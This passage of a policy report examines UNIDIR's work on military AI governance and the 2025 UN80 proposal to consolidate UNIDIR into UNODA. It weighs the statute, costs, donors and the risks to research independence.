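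| UNIDIR: 2025 regional consultations | States and other participants, region by region | Turning principles into national practice | UNIDIR's donors |
| UNIDIR: Centre of Excellence | States, companies and researchers | A permanent platform for AI governance | Donors including China, France, Russia, the UK and the US |

UNODA's and UNIDIR's work overlaps in subject as well as format. In UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, participants warn that AI may behave unpredictably when its data do not represent the place where an army uses it, and that operators may rely on it too much. UNIDIR had studied both problems by 2021 and published its own findings. Although UNODA was recording participants' views, a delegate looking for an introduction to the subject could reasonably use either body's work.

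*The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Paoli, 2025), written by two UNIDIR staff members, described governance initiatives as "mushrooming". In February 2026, as UN processes on military AI grew, UNIDIR called for coherence and better use of available resources. Four months later it opened the Centre. UNIDIR's website lists the conference, the Roundtable, the portal and a set of industry guidelines under the Centre, but at least three of these four are older than the Centre, so it is partly a new name for existing work.

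The October launch of another forum within the Centre is harder to defend on these grounds. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, called it the first international forum for the key players on the issue. That description is hard to accept given the June exchanges and three earlier international summits. The report also found UNIDIR's Director, Robin Geiss, vague about what the forum would do.

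Geiss justified having such a platform at UNIDIR by pointing out that all five major nuclear powers have helped fund the Centre. They include the United States, which voted against resolution 80/58 and skipped the meeting that followed. The five give UNIDIR little, so their political backing probably matters more than the money. A government that refuses to discuss military AI in a UN meeting may find it easier to support a research centre because it can't put a text to a vote.

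UNODA and UNIDIR more often appear at each other's events, or at someone else's, than organise events on military AI together. Besides Nakamitsu, Ulysse Richard of UNODA gave a short talk at the June conference. At a First Committee side event described by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, Nakamitsu sat on a panel with Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, and Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group. Few people work on these questions full time, and they meet often, which helps to explain both the duplication and how easily ideas spread.

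### UNIDIR and the REAIM summits

Many in this group first met outside the UN. The Netherlands started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023 to cover more than autonomous weapons and to include companies. Seoul hosted the second in 2024, and A Coruña, in Spain, hosted the third in February 2026. At the June exchanges, Kenya announced a fourth, to be held in Nairobi in April 2027. The summits produce political recommendations, which states may sign or ignore. Only 35 of 80 states signed at A Coruña, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

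UNIDIR advised all three host governments, starting well before the first summit. It also designed and ran the 2025 regional consultations and published a report on them. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* collects national policies and covers how states buy AI systems and what they do when something goes wrong with one. It includes figures on which assurances matter most to buyers of different kinds of military AI. A defence ministry could use this to write a purchasing policy, whatever happens in the General Assembly.

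UNIDIR's closeness to REAIM is a risk to its relations with Russia, though it seems to have done little visible harm so far. The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, and at the June exchanges Russia called the process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions. UNIDIR had advised that group for years. Yet a Russian diplomat joined one of the Institute's panels two days later, and Geiss counts Russia among the Centre's funders.

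### Working with the companies that sell military AI

At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a framework for responsible industry behaviour on military AI. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes it as a voluntary guideline for companies, intended to set a common baseline for their conduct and make responsible purchasing clearer to governments. Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation collaborated on it. Despite the launch, the text was still in progress in October, when UNIDIR planned consultations with software developers, defence firms, subcontractors and investors.

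Geiss argues that companies should be involved because their choices in design and development "determine whether AI-enabled military capabilities are ultimately reliable". Companies choose the training data, run many of the tests and often maintain the software after an army has bought it. A state legally reviewing a weapon therefore depends on the company's records.

Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reminded delegates that human rights law already binds states in peace and war, and that it covers the development of military AI as well as its use. The group was addressing governments, not UNIDIR, but its point also applies to the framework, because a company that reads about a legal duty in a voluntary guideline may treat the duty as optional.

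The other worry is a conflict of interest. Microsoft helps pay for UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, collaborated on the framework, and had an employee on the June panel about the industry's responsibilities. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the human rights office also met companies privately under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. These conditions may help company staff speak more frankly about failures, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether a company argued for a weaker clause.

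UNIDIR has partly answered this concern. Geiss says the guidelines will follow international law and ensure respect for human rights, and the human rights office's involvement makes that promise somewhat more credible. UNIDIR also states that collaboration "does not imply endorsement or entail binding commitments". That statement will reassure companies that fear being held to the guidelines more than critics who fear that companies wrote them. Publishing successive drafts, with a record of the changes companies requested, would answer those critics better.

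### Where the research is heading

UNIDIR's newest work focuses more on national policy than on treaty wording. On 19 October 2026 it published *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, which deals with AI in security and defence. Lopez Conte (2026) presents the guidelines as covering technical, legal and political questions. A government can adopt such a strategy without waiting for Russia or the United States to agree. The guidelines' influence would also be easier to trace than that of a study written for negotiators, because a ministry that used them would probably reuse their structure or cite them.

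A second subject is AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The June conference included short talks on agents in cyber defence and on attackers who exploit a victim's agents. In another, Richard of UNODA discussed decision-support systems that remember earlier exchanges and reorder their own priorities. Such systems make it harder to say when a human made a decision, since the officer may approve the final step after the software has chosen all the earlier ones.

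In October, UNIDIR announced a project on armed groups, which Geiss said already use AI for planning, operations and logistics. These groups do not attend the General Assembly or sign summit declarations, so the research's practical audience is the governments and companies that could keep AI tools from them.

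## The 2025 proposal to consolidate UNIDIR into UNODA

In March 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres began UN80, a programme to cut costs and duplication across the UN. In May an internal reform memo suggested merging UNIDIR with UNITAR, the training institute that had housed it in the early 1980s. By September Guterres had instead proposed merging UNIDIR into UNODA.

### What Guterres proposed

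The United Nations' *Shifting Paradigms* (2025), Guterres's progress report on the reforms, sets out plans for three research institutes in paragraph 90. UNIDIR would be "consolidated into" UNODA, and a crime research institute into the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, "to strengthen focus and reduce fragmentation". The third, which studies social development, would join the United Nations University. The report says "research independence will be fully respected" in all cases.

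Guterres did not explain there how an institute could belong to a department and stay independent of it, and he put no figure on the savings. He complained more generally that the UN's training and research bodies overlap, cost a lot and have fragile finances. UNIDIR accounted for $12.5 million, or about 6 per cent, of the roughly $211 million that the six bodies he listed spent.

In November the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Action Plan* (2025) made the proposal part of work package 23, "Disarmament". The package's only other task is to start moving the UN's regional disarmament centres into the premises of its regional commissions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of UNODA, leads the package and is therefore in charge of planning how her own department would absorb UNIDIR. She also sits on the steering committee that resolves disagreements about the reforms, but UNIDIR's Director does not.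 The Action Plan came with a warning that it did not "substitute for intergovernmental decisions".

### The subvention and the needs assessment

Less than a year earlier, UNODA had recommended that the regular budget pay for five more posts at UNIDIR: a deputy director, three heads of research programmes and a head of communications and partnerships. The recommendation came from an assessment of the Institute's financial needs, which the General Assembly had requested and UNODA carried out in December 2024 or January 2025 (UN documents give both dates). The posts would form part of an "irreducible core" of staff whom UNIDIR needs regardless of which projects its donors fund. The extra $1.3 million would have raised the subvention to about $2.1 million, still well under the statute's ceiling.

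The UN then ran short of money. The Assembly cut the Secretariat's 2026 budget by more than 9 per cent and its posts by 21 per cent, according to the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress Report* (2026). The revised budget also cut UNIDIR's subvention by 20 per cent, from about $786,000 to $629,154. The Director and the Executive Officer cost $718,582 in 2025, according to UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), so the reduced subvention falls about $89,000 short of their salaries. It also leaves nothing for the briefings and events it used to cover, which cost another $60,000. UNIDIR has asked for an exemption.

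The Director, Robin Geiss, advised the trustees in January 2026 that this might not be the best time to request the $1.3 million. They agreed, but wanted oversight bodies to mention the assessment in their reports so that UNIDIR could revive the request later. Meanwhile, UNIDIR is saving money by leaving its existing deputy director's post empty.

The assessment does not rule out consolidation, since UNODA's managers might do some of the work of the five new posts. But the officials who examined UNIDIR's needs thought it had too few senior staff, which weakens the case that merging it would save money.

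UNODA was also under financial pressure. In October 2025, Nakamitsu told the First Committee that the Secretariat could not deliver "the same for less" and asked states to consider the available resources before giving it new tasks (UNODA, 2025). UNIDIR raises most of its own money, so absorbing it would be useful to a department in that position.

### The joint task force

UNODA and UNIDIR formed a joint task force in January 2026 to prepare recommendations for Guterres. The trustees discussed the proposal that month. They welcomed closer alignment but stressed that UNIDIR must keep the autonomy guaranteed in Article I of its statute, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026).

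Nakamitsu and Geiss presented the task force's recommendations together on 23 June. The recommendations have three pillars: coordinated planning so that research and policy fit together better, more efficient operational support, and stronger external communications. UNODA and UNIDIR would first set up coordination mechanisms, then run pilot projects and synchronise more of their planning in 2026 and 2027. From 2028 they would move towards "a more integrated model".

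The trustees discussed the need to manage the risks to UNIDIR's independence, then endorsed the recommendations as "a practical and feasible way forward". The next step was a report to the UN80 secretariat.

The steps planned up to 2027 fall well short of consolidation. Two separate organisations could take all of them by simple agreement, and UNODA and UNIDIR already do some of this work together. Besides their course for diplomats, they have been running joint seminars to prepare for a new expert group on small arms technology. In his annual report, Geiss offers "strategic alignment" with UNODA and calls UNIDIR's autonomy essential. The task force appears to have quietly replaced a merger with a cooperation agreement.

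The trustees have endorsed moving towards a "more integrated model", but their published account does not define it, so what will happen in 2028 is uncertain. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have a large say in what the model looks like.

### Whether the statute can stand

Nakamitsu and Geiss told the trustees that the plan could work within existing mandates and governance arrangements, including UNIDIR's statute. The table compares some possible changes with the statute's rules. The first two changes are close to the task force's pillars, and the others are steps a full consolidation might involve.

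| Change | Rule in the statute | Would it need a General Assembly vote? |
|---|---|---|
| UNODA and UNIDIR plan research together | The trustees adopt the programme (Article III) | No, if the trustees keep the final decision |
| They share finance, personnel or communications services | UNIDIR reimburses the UN for administrative support (Article IX) | Probably not |
| UNODA approves UNIDIR's programme and budget | The trustees do this (Article III) | Yes |
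| The High Representative directs UNIDIR's researchers | The Director does this (Article IV) | Yes |
| UNIDIR becomes a branch of UNODA | UNIDIR is an autonomous institution (Article I) | Yes |

So the claim about existing mandates is right for the early stages, mainly because the task force asked for so little, but it would be wrong for consolidation in the ordinary sense.

Another UN80 merger supports this reading. In the paragraph before the one on UNIDIR, Guterres proposed merging the UN System Staff College (UNSSC), which trains UN employees, into UNITAR. The boards of both bodies considered a draft report on the merger, according to UNITAR (2026). The General Assembly then passed a resolution on it on 3 September 2026 by 132 votes to 4, with one abstention, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. The new institute is due to start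 on 1 January 2027, according to UNSSC (2026). It will take over the mandates, staff, assets and liabilities of both bodies. Turning UNIDIR into part of UNODA would involve a similar transfer, so it is hard to see why states should vote on one merger and not the other.

Switzerland's delegate said this was the only resolution put to states under the part of UN80 on structural change. States had therefore not voted on UNIDIR by then, and no decision about it appears to have followed.

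The debate suggests that governments would not approve such a proposal without scrutiny. Russia moved to postpone the vote and lost by 60 to 7, but 47 states abstained. Several governments that supported the merger disliked the way it was proposed. Italy complained that the draft had arrived by email on a Friday night in August. Switzerland was not convinced that the merger rested on a sound cost-benefit analysis, and wanted any further change to the two bodies' structure to go to the board, the Assembly's budget advisers and the Assembly itself. Mexico, Brazil and Iran said that the rushed procedure should not become a precedent. These governments were discussing training institutes, but Switzerland and Italy are also among UNIDIR's largest donors and would presumably expect at least as much consultation about its future.

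However, the Secretary-General can bypass the Assembly by choosing both UNIDIR's Director and its trustees. A future Secretary-General could pick a Director who routinely clears studies with UNODA, and trustees who do not object, without changing the statute. The statute protects UNIDIR much better against a formal takeover than against this kind of informal control.

### Cost, duplication and relevance

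Guterres's cost argument is the weakest part of the case for consolidation. UNIDIR receives less than $800,000 a year from the regular budget, so states could save at most that much on their compulsory contributions, and only if they stopped paying for its Director.

A merger might save donors some money on administration. In 2025 UNIDIR spent $1.36 million of donors' money on support costs, which include budgeting, fundraising, communications and services from the UN Office at Geneva. If sharing this work with UNODA cut the cost by a quarter, UNIDIR would save about $340,000, or 2.5 per cent of its spending. But a merger could also raise costs if UNODA made UNIDIR's researchers UN staff, because UNIDIR hires them as contractors through another UN body, which costs less. Guterres also plans a common administrative platform for UN offices in Geneva. If UNIDIR could use that platform, it might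 get cheaper services without joining UNODA.

His argument about duplication is stronger. In his May 2026 progress report, he described UN bodies that were founded at different times, develop activities with little reference to one another, and sometimes compete because of how donors fund them. UNODA's MAPS Dialogues and UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence fit that description fairly well. But a shared calendar and an agreement about who runs which events would solve most of these problems, and the task force's plan could provide both.

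The task force argues that joint planning would bring research closer to policy, which seems the best reason for change. UNODA's staff attend the negotiations and know which paragraphs delegations are stuck on. If they told UNIDIR a year ahead what research a session was likely to need, the institute could have a study ready while delegations were still forming their positions.

### Credibility and donors

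The trustees and Geiss argue for UNIDIR's autonomy, mostly in general terms. The trustees' published account refers to "potential risks" without listing them.

One risk is that UNIDIR could lose the trust of rival governments, which the trustees were pleased it had kept. The United States, for example, has helped to pay for UNIDIR's Centre despite staying away from UNODA's June consultations. If the Centre belonged to UNODA, American officials would have to ask whether their money was supporting a process they opposed. This risk shouldn't be overstated, because UNODA also has to work with every government and has its own reasons to stay neutral. Joining UNODA would probably make UNIDIR's research look more official, and therefore more dangerous to a government that disliked the findings, but not partisan.

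The other worry is that consolidation could discourage donors, but the evidence so far is reassuring. By mid-2026, nine months after the proposal became public, UNIDIR had received $13.2 million from 36 donors, compared with $7.8 million from 21 a year earlier. However, these donors were still funding an institute with its own statute and trustees, and they might be less willing to fund a branch of the Secretariat.

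Losing a few donors would also hurt UNIDIR. The European Union and a Geneva foundation supplied about half of its contributions in the first quarter of 2026. On cautious assumptions, UNIDIR expects to spend $14.4 million in 2027 and take in $10.2 million, covering the difference with savings from earlier years. Guterres has reason to worry about UNIDIR's fragile finances, but a merger that deterred one or two large donors would make them worse.

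### What is at stake for research on military AI

Changes to how UNIDIR plans its work would heavily affect the Security and Technology Programme, its largest research team. The pilots and the closer integration after them would also overlap with the CCW's two years of work on an autonomous weapons instrument. Better planning could help delegates get technical advice on time.

Consolidation might displace the longer-term research that UNIDIR's statute calls for but no current negotiation requires, such as its recent work on AI agents and on armed groups' use of AI. A UNODA official with a session to prepare in six months would reasonably want the same researchers to work on the draft text instead. The longer-term studies would repeatedly be left out of the work plan, even if nobody forbade them.

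Freedom to publish matters most when a study embarrasses a government. Suppose a UNIDIR researcher finds that officers using the American targeting software Maven approved most of its suggestions within seconds. UNODA wants the United States to attend the next round of talks on military AI, and publishing the study that month could make the country less likely to attend. Under the present statute, UNODA can ask UNIDIR to wait, and UNIDIR's Director can refuse. If the Director reported to the head of UNODA, the study might still be published, but perhaps after the talks and without naming the United States.

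A promise to respect research independence leaves open who would decide what UNIDIR publishes and when. The trustees could settle this by stating, before the pilots end, that the Director alone decides, and by reserving part of each year's programme for work that UNODA has not requested. Their next session is in January 2027.
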